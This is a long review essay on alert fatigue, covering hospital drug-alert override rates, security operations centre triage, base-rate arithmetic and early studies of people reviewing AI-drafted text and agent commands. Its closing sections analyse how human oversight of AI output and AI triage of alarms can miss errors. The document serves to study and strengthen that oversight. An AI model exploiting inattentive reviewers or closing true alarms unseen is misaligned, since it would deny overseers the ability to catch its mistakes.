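Both people have an override rate of 90%, but one misses five times as many real problems as the other. High override rates in hospitals could come from either kind of behaviour.

Four later laboratory experiments with 256 participants support this reply. When no more than half of the alarms were true and people had no way to verify them, most left a significant number unanswered. They were much less likely to do so when they could check whether an alarm was valid, even when checking took more effort. But the workload from other tasks affected the result, so a busy person may benefit less from being able to check.

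The defence is therefore weakest for people who have little to check against or no time to check. A developer whose permission prompt shows one line of code and the name of a script could open the script and read it. A developer who approves without reading it has no more evidence about that command than the random responder has about an alarm.

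## Overridden alerts in hospitals, 2000–2026

Someone who ignores 90% of alarms may be responding at random or may be checking each alarm against better evidence. Hospitals have a lot of data on this because the software that warns doctors about the drugs they order also records how they respond. Researchers have checked patients' charts to find out which ignored warnings deserved attention.

### From order to override

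In a computerised order-entry system, a doctor chooses a drug, dose and route on the screen. Before the order goes through, the software checks the patient's record for allergies and possible drug interactions, and many systems also consider age, pregnancy or kidney function. The rules for these checks often come from a commercial drug database.

Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, describe how allergy alerts work at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. If the patient's allergy list names the drug the doctor is ordering, the software reports a definite match. If the list names another drug of the same class, it reports a probable match, as when a doctor orders codeine for a patient with a recorded morphine allergy. A possible match is looser still and can link the diuretic furosemide with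 the antibiotic Bactrim. In each case a message halts the order. The doctor can accept the warning, or override it and pick a reason from a menu.

A clinician who checks an AI-drafted reply to a patient is judging text they did not write, whereas a prescriber who gets an alert has just chosen the drug and may know that the patient took it last month without trouble.

A patient's allergy record may also be wrong. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) explains that staff sometimes enter ordinary side effects as allergies, and that such entries are hard to remove. At one medical centre, 55 patients came back within a year of a skin test that had found no penicillin allergy, and staff relisted the allergy for 20 of them without proper grounds.

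### Override rates

Heleen van der Sijs led the order-entry project at the Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam. In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), she recalls that doctors complained to her about useless alerts and admitted that they often confirmed orders without reading them. She, Aarts and colleagues then reviewed 17 papers to find out how common this was. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), they report that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts, but only about a quarter of serious overdose warnings.

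One of the larger data sets since then comes from the emergency department of the Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) analysed 18 months of records from 611 doctors. The doctors' 748,339 drug orders raised 102,887 alerts, about one for every seven orders. The doctors overrode 63.8% of the alerts.

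Two-thirds of these alerts concerned the dose. Doctors overrode 65.3% of dose alerts and 51.9% of allergy alerts. They overrode 68.6% of alerts for the least severely ill patients and 57.1% for the most severely ill. Faculty members overrode a smaller share than residents (55.9% versus 64.2%), although one might expect senior doctors to override more because they already know the information in the alerts. However, faculty saw fewer than 2% of the alerts.

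The Seoul system shows each warning as a line of text inside the order instead of interrupting the doctor, so there is no override button. Yoo and colleagues counted an override when the doctor completed the order without changing what triggered the alert. Their method was 95% accurate when compared with a chart review by two clinicians, but it does not distinguish a doctor who read the warning and disagreed from one who never noticed it. The fairly low override rate could come from the less intrusive display or from this way of counting.

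Other hospitals have far more alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient drug orders in a Saudi Arabian study, and a combined override rate of 95% for inpatients and outpatients. At the Birmingham hospital, doctors overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts they received in 2023.

Where researchers have followed the same hospitals for years, override rates have tended to rise. *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues) covers ten years of allergy alerts at two academic medical centres. According to Légat and colleagues, the override rate there rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, so the share of alerts that doctors accepted fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%. Légat and colleagues also cite a smaller study in which overrides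 of allergy alerts rose from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006.

Doctors may have become less responsive over those years, or the alerts may have become less useful as allergy lists grew and the same warnings came back. Software changes complicate the comparison further. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, studied a hospital that replaced its own system, which staff had tuned over many years, with a commercial one. Both alerts and overrides became much more frequent. Because this change came with the new software, the doctors' vigilance is unlikely to explain it.

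### How many overrides are mistakes

To judge an override, reviewers need the patient's chart and a rule for what the doctor should have done. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of override rates and reasons, most of which also judged whether overrides were appropriate. Overall, reviewers, usually pharmacists or doctors, rated between 29.4% and 100% of overrides as appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts and 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. We can learn little about doctors in general from a range as wide as the second. Reviewers within a study agreed closely with each other, but they applied the same criteria, and another hospital might have chosen different ones.

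The reasons doctors select for overriding alerts are weak evidence. "Will monitor" is among the most common, and a doctor can choose it without reading the alert. Physicians at the Birmingham hospital told Masud and colleagues that they often anticipate a false alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. In the Saudi study, 37.7% of overrides had no recorded reason.

Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Doctors overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, and about 60% of overrides were appropriate. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *73% of medication-related EHR alerts are overridden*, overrides were appropriate far less often when the alert proposed a change because of the patient's poor kidney function (2.2%)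 or age (26.4%).

Together, the override rate and the share of appropriate overrides set a lower limit on the miss rate for alerts that deserved a response. If O is the override rate and A the share of overrides that are appropriate, then wrongly dismissed alerts make up O(1 − A) of all alerts. The doctor accepted the remaining 1 − O. Even if every accepted alert deserved a response, the miss rate is at least:

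O(1 − A) / [O(1 − A) + (1 − O)]

Poly and colleagues list Nanji's figures for three types of alert, and the last column applies this formula to them:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Lowest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 81.9% | 96.5% | 14% |
| Drug interaction | 68.2% | 62.0% | 45% |
| Duplicate drug | 51.9% | 98.0% | 2% |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts most often but may have missed few that mattered. They overrode interaction alerts less often but still dismissed at least 45% of those that warranted a response. A hospital that ranked its alerts by override rate would therefore focus on the wrong type. The calculation assumes that the reviewed overrides were typical and leaves out dangerous orders that raised no alert.

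In a 2002 study that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, Oppenheim and colleagues measured such a miss rate directly and found that doctors had overridden 48% of correct alerts. But a correct alert does not always call for a change of treatment. In another study from the same review, Weingart and colleagues found that reviewers agreed with the doctor in 95.6% of the cases where the doctor had overridden a valid alert, for example because the patient needed both of the interacting drugs.

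### Harm after an override

Between July 2016 and April 2017, doctors in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. Researchers selected 2,448 overrides from categories they considered frequent and clinically important, and two pharmacists judged 81.6% of them appropriate. If those overrides were typical of the rest, the formula gives a miss rate of at least 59%, which means that doctors dismissed most of the alerts that mattered even though most of their overrides were appropriate.

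Doctors overrode only 2.3% of warnings about drugs unsuitable for older patients, a lower rate than for other alerts, perhaps because these warnings were specific to the patient. Of those overrides, 85.7% were inappropriate.

The patient received the drug in 1,636 of the 2,448 cases, and 56 of those treatments led to a possible or definite injury of the kind the alert had warned about. Such injuries followed 16.5% of inappropriate overrides and 2.7% of appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of injury were about six times as high after an inappropriate override.

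That ratio supports the reviewers' judgement about which overrides were risky. However, appropriate overrides were so much more common that most of the injuries followed them. The two rates and the total of 56 imply about 43 injuries after appropriate overrides and about 13 after inappropriate ones. All but four of the 56 were only "possible" drug injuries, which could have had another cause in patients this ill.

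Other studies found less harm. An earlier study of intensive care covered more than 47,000 overridden alerts. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government agency's patient-safety website, reports that the researchers found seven injuries in their sample and that injuries were more likely when the doctor had overridden the alert in error. Wong and colleagues reviewed 43 overrides of alerts about drug pairs that doctors are never supposed to combine and found no injuries, though a rare injury could easily fail to appear in so few cases.

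In primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at the doctors who overrode interaction alerts most often. Reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate. The other overrides exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. Exposure to risk is a weaker finding than injury, but it is a reason not to dismiss these overrides as harmless.

### Overload or desensitisation

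Alert fatigue has two meanings in this literature. Van der Sijs and colleagues describe a mental state in which too many alerts use up a doctor's time and energy, so that the doctor ignores important ones along with the rest. Légat and colleagues quote a definition in which doctors gradually stop responding to a particular alert because they have seen it so often. A hospital should send fewer useless alerts if the problem is overload, but changing how an old alert looks might be enough if the problem is desensitisation.

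Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both ideas in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using three and a half years of records from a network of community clinics in and around New York. The 112 clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) received 326,203 drug alerts about allergies and interactions, and 1,266,325 reminders, such as that a patient was due for a vaccine or a cancer screening. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19.4% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

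If overload causes clinicians to override alerts, those with more work, more complicated work or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer. The amount of work, measured in patients or visits, made no difference, but the likelihood that a clinician would accept any given reminder dropped by 30% for each additional reminder per visit. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, while those who received fewer accepted 26.7%.

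A 30% drop in the acceptance rate is large enough that adding a reminder can reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 25% of them, or 0.75 per visit. A fourth reminder would lower the acceptance rate to 17.5%, or 0.70 per visit, so the patient would get slightly less of the recommended care.

The researchers could not review more than a million alerts for usefulness, so they used repetition as a proxy. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. Acceptance of reminders fell by 10% with every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. After dismissing a reminder, clinicians dismissed 87.9% of its repeats, compared with 99.9% for drug alerts.

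To look for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders among 46 clinicians. Desensitisation should have made acceptance peak early and then decline as the novelty wore off. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in patients over 65 showed this pattern. Patients who come in late in the season have often had the vaccine elsewhere, which probably explains the decline. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then fell slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

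This is decent evidence against desensitisation, but it comes from only six reminders, and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of others. If they were already desensitised, their responses to a new reminder might not decline further. Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about potential clinical trial participants fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

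The case for overload is also uncertain because cause and effect could run the other way. A clinician who ignores a reminder may see it again at the next visit, so a low acceptance rate can produce more reminders and more repeats. Clinicians with many reminders also tended to have sicker patients. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which is evidence against overload, but Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients explains this result.

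There is some evidence that people pay less attention to messages as they receive more of them. In a trial of public-health messages, each additional message per week reduced recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41%. But across the 17 papers in the 2006 review, hospitals with more alerts did not have higher override rates.

Both explanations concern weeks and months of exposure. Ancker and colleagues did not compare the start and end of a working day, so their results don't show the effect of time on task. The results fit better with the laboratory experiments on unreliable alarms, in which people responded about as often as they expected an alarm to be true. For someone who approves an AI agent's commands, the nearest equivalent of a repeated alert is a prompt about a command they have already approved in the same project, and such prompts would be obvious ones to cut first.

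### Cases of injury and death

In 2013 the journal *Pediatrics* published the case of a two-year-old boy whose record listed an allergy to sulfonamide antibiotics. Hospital staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts to give him other drugs. When a new allergy alert appeared among the old ones, staff kept giving him an unsuitable drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Study* reports that so many overrides had desensitised the staff.

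The staff's behaviour is only part of the cause. They could not have given him those drugs without dismissing the alerts, so the software made overriding a normal step in his care. The facts also fit either meaning of alert fatigue. The staff may have grown used to the warning, or may have been unable to pick out one new warning among a hundred old ones.

A death in the Boston intensive care study is harder to attribute. The patient arrived with a QTc interval of 535 milliseconds. This interval measures how long the heart takes to recover electrically after each beat, and the researchers counted anything over 500 as an injury in itself. A doctor overrode an alert and added trazodone to ritonavir, which the patient already took at home. The patient, who was also receiving quetiapine for agitation, had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. Reviewers judged that the override was possibly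 related, but the patient's heart was already vulnerable before the alert, and quetiapine may have contributed.

Override rates leave out cases in which no alert appears. Fierce Healthcare also describes a patient at the Memphis VA Medical Center whose aspirin allergy a nurse had entered in the electronic record. The doctor handwrote an order for an anti-inflammatory drug that people with this allergy should not take, so the order bypassed the software.

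### Tiers and hard stops

Many systems show every warning in the same way, whether it concerns a trivial interaction or a deadly one. Tiering means presenting alerts differently according to severity. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two academic medical centres that used the same software to detect interactions. One displayed its alerts in tiers and the other did not. The study covered 71,350 alerts over a year:

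| Severity of the interaction | Accepted with tiers | Accepted without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |

The tiered system put a hard stop on the most severe alerts, so doctors could not complete the order as written. The 100% figure therefore does not show that doctors paid more attention. A hard stop prevents misses when its rule is right, but it also prevents doctors from overriding the rule when it is wrong.

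The moderately severe alerts are the better test of tiering because doctors could still override them. Doctors accepted these alerts nearly three times as often at the hospital with tiers. Differences in staff or patients could explain part of the gap, since the researchers compared two hospitals rather than one hospital before and after a change. Paterno and colleagues also measured whether doctors complied with the alerts but did not assess whether they should have.

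The 34% is revealing in itself. Without tiers, doctors overrode two-thirds of the most dangerous interactions.

Telling doctors how serious an alert is may backfire. When van der Sijs stated each alert's seriousness in its text, doctors knew more about each one but overrode more of them. That might be an improvement if the additional overrides were of alerts labelled as minor.

### Removing useless alerts

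An urban medical centre stopped showing alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity, and the share of drug orders that raised an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. At a children's hospital that Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital removed irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards.

The override rate can fall like this without anyone becoming more attentive. At the original rate of 93%, the pharmacists would have accepted 70 of every 1,000 alerts. If the hospital had removed 500 alerts that they always overrode, they would have accepted the same 70 out of the remaining 500, and the override rate would have dropped to exactly 86%. To show that removing alerts reduces fatigue, researchers have to track responses to the alerts that remain.

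Choosing which alerts to remove is also difficult. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, asked doctors and pharmacists which common interaction alerts their hospital could safely switch off. Switching alerts off for the whole hospital proved problematic, because doctors differed in what they knew about drugs and departments differed in how routinely they monitored patients. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, discuss sending some alerts to pharmacists instead of the prescriber.

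Masud and colleagues looked for a way to filter allergy alerts patient by patient. Only 9.7% of the alerts at their hospital were definite matches between the drug and the listed allergy. In 70% of cases the patient had received the same drug before, which suggests they could tolerate it. In 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was listed. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital might be able to suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts safely.

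The lower figure is easier to defend because a dose given before the allergy was recorded may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose is only indirect evidence, since a record that a nurse gave the drug doesn't show how the patient responded.

The study's own counts also suggest that the filter would do little to lower the override rate. Doctors accepted 718 of the 71,357 alerts about drugs the patient had received before and 356 of the 30,135 others. Suppressing the first group would spare doctors 70% of the interruptions, but they would still override 98.8% of the remaining alerts. It would also remove two-thirds of the alerts that doctors had accepted.

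Doctors' responses hardly varied with the danger either. They overrode 98.5% of alerts for potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. Masud and colleagues suggest that doctors may override most interruptions out of habit. If so, doctors would need time to learn that a better filter's alerts were worth reading. A person who has spent months approving an AI agent's prompts without reading them might also be slow to notice that the prompts had improved.

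### Alert counts and patient harm

None of these evaluations shows that fewer patients were harmed. Paterno and colleagues measured compliance, the children's hospital measured overrides, and Masud and colleagues proposed a filter without testing it. Légat and colleagues found only one study that specifically reported patient outcomes for allergy alerts, and in that study injuries after overrides were infrequent. AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019) states that drug alerts have yet to improve clinical outcomes.

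Electronic ordering as a whole has a better record on errors. Van der Sijs cites an American hospital where serious medication errors that nobody intercepted fell by 86% with a computerised system. Some of that drop came from orders being easier to read, and the hospital achieved it only after four and a half years of measuring errors and adjusting the software. A hospital could similarly test an alert filter by logging the suppressed alerts without showing them, then counting how many of those patients had the reaction the alert warned about.

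## Alerts in security operations centres, 2000–2026

Computer-security teams, like doctors, dismiss most of their alerts, but they may never learn that a dismissal was a mistake because attackers try to leave no record. Hospital researchers could judge a doctor's decision to override an alert because the patient's chart often recorded what happened afterwards.

### From sensor to analyst

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Some organisations run their own, while others pay an outside provider whose analysts watch several customers' systems at once.

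The first alerts come from tools such as intrusion detection systems. Many of these compare activity with signatures, patterns from known attacks. Others learn what is normal for a user or machine and flag anything unusual. A central SIEM (security information and event management) platform gathers these alerts along with logs and other records. It raises an alarm when they match a rule that the SOC's staff have written.

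A first-line analyst then takes the alarm from a queue and decides whether it is real. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes analysts who check whether the activity is still going on and which programs were running on the machine. A written procedure called a playbook often sets out the steps. If the alarm looks serious, the analyst passes it to a senior colleague or, at an outside provider, to the customer, who decides what to do.

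### Axelsson's base-rate argument

An analyst's queue can consist mostly of false alarms even when the detection software is very accurate. Axelsson showed why in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a network with a few dozen workstations.

Axelsson assumed that the network produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each of which affected ten records. If the software judges records in groups of ten, it examines 100,000 events a day, and two of them are intrusions. The table applies the formula for positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are true, to these numbers:

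| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | PPV if the software detects every intrusion | PPV if it detects 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

In Axelsson's example, software that wrongly flags only one harmless event in a thousand still produces about 50 false alarms for every true one. Better detection hardly helps, because the example has only two intrusions to find. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the usefulness of intrusion detection and would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

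He compared this target with published tests. Systems that looked for unusual behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some signature-based systems came close to the target, including the best one in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency. However, the systems in that evaluation detected far fewer of the attacks that were new to them.

Axelsson's argument also needs an assumption about how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, which nobody had tested at the time. He relied on studies of power stations and other industrial plants, and judged that most operators would lose faith in a system if half of its alarms were false. The students in the 1995 experiment by Bliss and colleagues reacted less drastically. When they expected half of the alarms to be true, most of them still responded to about half.

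A low PPV alone also does not justify ignoring alarms. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the network produces about 102 alarms a day, which an analyst who spends four minutes on each can check in just under seven hours. Checking them all is worthwhile if missing an intrusion costs more than 50 times as much as a needless check, and a serious intrusion easily could. At a rate of 1%, there would be about 1,000 alarms a day, too many for one analyst to check.

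Axelsson guessed the intrusion rate, and his example fits short attacks best. An intruder who uses a stolen password for weeks leaves many more traces, and each one gives the software another chance to detect the intrusion.

### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

Alahmadi and colleagues first surveyed 20 security practitioners, and 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. Some worked at large organisations that received more than 100,000 alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. That is over 5,000 alerts per analyst, or one every six seconds of an eight-hour shift, so these teams cannot read every alert individually.

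The researchers then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. They reached the interviewees through senior managers they already knew, so the sample was not random.

The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate. He added that his team still had to look at all the alarms. One survey respondent said that 1 in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

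Interviewees also used "false positive" for two different things. In a false alarm, the tool reports a security problem that does not exist. In what one interviewee called a benign trigger, the tool correctly detects what it was designed to detect, but the activity is legitimate or the organisation has decided to accept it. For example, some signatures detect outdated versions of Java, and companies that knowingly keep old versions get large numbers of correct alerts about them.

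Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the supposed 99% false positives were benign triggers. Their evidence is thin, because nobody sorted a sample of alarms and counted them. The 99% figure came from an analyst at one SOC, and the clearest statement that benign triggers were the majority came from an incident responder at another, who was speaking from experience.

Some alarms fit both descriptions. One customer sold a product called a drop table, apparently a folding side table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data. The text matched the signature exactly, but there was no security problem.

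The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because a more precise signature would reduce false alarms, while reducing benign triggers requires the software or the analyst to know more about the organisation. One team investigated a burst of unusual network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another analyst was misled when a customer's network went quiet on Fridays because its staff did not work that day.

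The distinction may also explain a disagreement in the research. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with SOC staff who did not regard false positives as a major problem. People who count only the tool's mistakes will report far fewer false positives than people who count every alarm that requires no action.

Both kinds lower the share of alarms worth acting on, so both could cause alert fatigue. Some interviewees described something similar to alert fatigue, including one who had little respect for alarms from systems that did not show why they had fired. But fear of missing something had the opposite effect on analysts at outside providers, who passed many doubtful alarms to customers. This lenient criterion protects the provider but leaves the customer with more false alarms.

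### Rare attacks among ordinary emails

When only 1% of the alerts in a queue are real, analysts face both rare attacks and frequent false alarms, and interviews cannot show which of these leads them to miss attacks. In 2018 Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock published an experiment that tested the effect of rarity alone. Participants did simulated clerical work with emails containing sensitive personal information. Each person handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks.

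Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails, and accuracy fell more steeply as attacks became rarer. Everyone handled the same number of emails, so time on task is unlikely to explain the difference.

The size of the effect is less certain because the study was small. According to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), the participants were 33 students. Each person in the 1% group saw only three attacks. If the groups were equal in size, the 1% group saw 33 attacks in total and the 20% group saw 660. However, the direction of the result agrees with the research on baggage and mammograms. Sawyer's dissertation, *Effects of Signal Probability on Multitasking-Based Distraction* (2015), also found higher accuracy with more frequent targets in simulated driving and battlefield tasks.

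Sawyer and Hancock described a "prevalence paradox", in which better filters make people worse at catching the attacks that remain. Even with a higher miss rate, fewer attacks may succeed overall. Suppose 200 of 1,000 emails are attacks and people miss 10% of them, so 20 succeed. A filter that removes 95% of the attacks leaves ten. Even if people miss all ten, only half as many succeed as before. The filter does more harm than good only if people also become careless about attacks it cannot stop, or if those that get through are much more damaging.

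People also miss many phishing emails when phishing is common. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants classified 25.3% of phishing emails as legitimate and 11.2% of legitimate emails as phishing. Their overall accuracy of 82.1% implies that nearly half of the emails were phishing. Rarity therefore cannot fully explain the miss rate in ordinary work, because some phishing emails are convincing.

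Kaspersky suggests sending employees occasional simulated phishing emails to keep them alert. The company sells this kind of training, and the experiment did not test it.

### Forty minutes of simulated monitoring

Sawyer had earlier worked on an experiment about time on task. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, had 24 people at a US Air Force laboratory watch two lists of internet addresses, each with a port number that identifies a type of connection. At every update, a new entry appeared at the top of each list and pushed the others down. Watchers had three seconds to press a key if the new entry matched one still on the list. The researchers varied the pace and the share of updates that contained a match, with six people in each condition. The table gives the percentage of matches that people detected:

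| Updates per minute | Updates with a match | First 10 minutes | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 88 | 96 | 96 | 75 |
| 16 | 5% | 60 | 60 | 58 | 44 |
| 8 | 20% | 96 | 92 | 89 | 80 |
| 16 | 20% | 77 | 78 | 77 | 78 |
| All conditions | | 80 | 81 | 80 | 69 |

On average, detection held steady for half an hour and then dropped, much later than it had for Mackworth's watchers. This delay may help explain why Gyles and colleagues found almost no change in their network-monitoring task, which lasted only 12 minutes.

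In the condition with eight updates a minute and 5% matches, the fall from 96% to 75% represents only five more misses, because the six watchers together saw just 24 matches in each ten-minute period. With 16 updates a minute and 20% matches, there was no drop. The statistical analysis did not show that the decline differed between conditions, but such a difference could easily go undetected with only six people in each group.

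False alarms were below 1%, and the researchers did not analyse them. The result could therefore reflect a stricter criterion, more lapses or lower sensitivity.

Pace affected detection more than time on task did. People detected 89% of matches at eight updates a minute and 66% at 16. Rarity seemed to matter only at the faster pace, where people detected 56% of matches when they were rare and 77% when they were frequent, although this interaction fell just short of statistical significance. Sawyer and colleagues recommend 30-minute shifts. But their participants could not control the pace, while analysts who work through a queue often can, as could the mammogram readers whose detection held up for two hours.

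Sawyer and colleagues also warn that an attacker could exploit the prevalence effect. The attacker would flood a network with harmless activity that the software flags and analysts easily dismiss, then hide a real attack among it. Axelsson recalls a similar idea from 1948 about ordinary alarm systems, that an intruder should try to get past them while a building is in normal use, because staff used to false alarms will probably be lax if an alarm goes off.

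### The Target breach

In 2013 attackers broke into the network of the US retailer Target and installed malware to steal customers' credit card data. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that Target had bought a $1.6 million detection tool from the security company FireEye months earlier. The tool detected the malware and raised a high-risk alarm. Target's SOC in Bangalore noticed the alarm and passed it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action.

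The known sequence of events in this breach shows only that the software raised a correct alarm, the first-line analysts escalated it, and someone then failed to act on it. This does not establish that alert fatigue was the cause, although people often treat the breach as an example of it. Alahmadi and colleagues raise the possibility that the security team was sceptical of the alarm.

To attribute the failure to fatigue, an investigator would need to know how many alarms Bangalore sent to Minneapolis, how many of them were false, and how staff had responded to others with the same risk rating. If Minneapolis usually acted on high-risk alarms, something else went wrong with this one. Staff might have been unsure who was responsible, or might not have understood what the new tool was reporting. The alarm also stands out in hindsight because the breach made it famous, while any harmless alarms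 that looked just like it have been forgotten.

False alarms may also have contributed by making staff reluctant to let the tool act on its own. It could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues explain that most SOCs avoid automatic responses because a false alarm could then disrupt the business. Fully attentive people can reasonably make that choice, but the response then depends on someone reading the alarm and acting on it.

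### AI triage of alerts

An AI system can shorten an analyst's queue by judging the alarms first. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, only two of the 20 practitioners used machine-learning tools. Interviewees gave several reasons, including the lack of historical data for training and of any body that could certify the models for government networks. One analyst expected many false alarms because people's behaviour varies from day to day. These answers are from 2022 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to current use.

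An AI system that closes alarms before anyone reads them is another filter, and it should be judged by which alarms it closes. Suppose Axelsson's network produces 100 false alarms and two true ones a day, and an AI system closes 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the true ones. The analyst now gets about 12 alarms a day instead of 102, and the PPV rises from 2% to 15%. This would probably make the analyst more willing to investigate. But the system also closes a true alarm without anyone seeing it about once every five days, or 73 times a year.

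A report that the system closed 90% of false alarms and saved several hours a day would not reveal those 73. An evaluator has to take a random sample of the closed alarms and have people investigate them without knowing the system's verdict. The sample must be large, because only about one closed alarm in 450 is true in this example.

Alahmadi and colleagues propose training such systems on analysts' feedback. But if analysts dismiss a true alarm out of habit, the system could learn to dismiss similar ones.

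AI triage should be compared with how well people judge the same alarms. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested 12 employees of a working SOC on real alarms from their workplace. They decided correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their decisions correctly.

The 83% overall accuracy figure combines missed attacks with harmless alarms mistaken for attacks. If most of the alarms were harmless, an employee could have scored well by dismissing everything, so the employees may have missed many attacks despite their high accuracy. They also knew that someone would check their answers. Their weak explanations are a problem for later audits, because an analyst's written reason may be of little use in judging whether the decision was right.

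### Missed attacks

Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports on a survey of hundreds of security professionals by Vectra, a company that sells threat detection. Respondents said that false positives were burning them out and letting real threats through. The survey is reasonable evidence that many analysts are frustrated, but weak evidence about missed attacks, because respondents can only guess at attacks they did not notice. Vectra also benefits commercially if people believe that existing tools are inadequate. Even an accurate count of ignored alerts, like a hospital's override rate, would not show how many of those alerts needed a response.

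SOCs rarely know their miss rates. Sawyer and colleagues point out that a successful attack may leave no trace, and that analysts who pass a suspicious case to another team seldom learn the outcome. Experience is also misleading. If Axelsson's software detects 70% of intrusions, it misses about 219 a year, yet an analyst who assumes that no alarm means no intrusion will be right more than 99.999% of the time.

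A SOC can estimate part of its miss rate by investigating a sample of the alarms that its analysts dismissed. This sample excludes attacks that raised no alarm, so the organisation can also stage attacks on its own network without warning the analysts, and count how many the software detects and how many of those the analysts act on. Like the fictional threats in luggage scans, staged attacks may not resemble real ones and, if frequent, may make analysts more alert than usual.

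## Direct tests of people reviewing AI text, code and actions, 2023–2026

Researchers have planted errors in AI output to measure how many reviewers miss, much as airports insert fictional threats into luggage scans. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists read mammograms alongside AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. In 2025 Biro and colleagues asked primary-care doctors to edit AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. Participants in both studies missed some of the errors. Neither study measured whether people missed more errors the longer they worked.

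Reviewers may find few cues in AI-drafted messages about which ones need attention. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a simulation by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 healthcare professionals evaluated replies to patients written by GPT-3.5 or by doctors. They correctly identified 73% of the AI replies but only half of the doctors' replies, which implies a d′ of about 0.6 for telling the two apart. The AI and doctors' replies did not differ significantly in accuracy or relevance. Kaur and colleagues did not test whether readers would catch a wrong reply, but reviewers who look closely only when a draft sounds artificial will often misjudge which drafts need checking.

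Some serious errors are also rare. The same review covers a test by Tse and colleagues in which GPT-4 answered messages from teenage patients and the adults who write on their behalf. The AI disclosed unrequested confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases. A doctor could easily review a hundred such drafts without seeing a disclosure of this kind. Experimenters usually have to include errors at a much higher rate, because otherwise they would need thousands of drafts.

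### Silent defects in AI-written code

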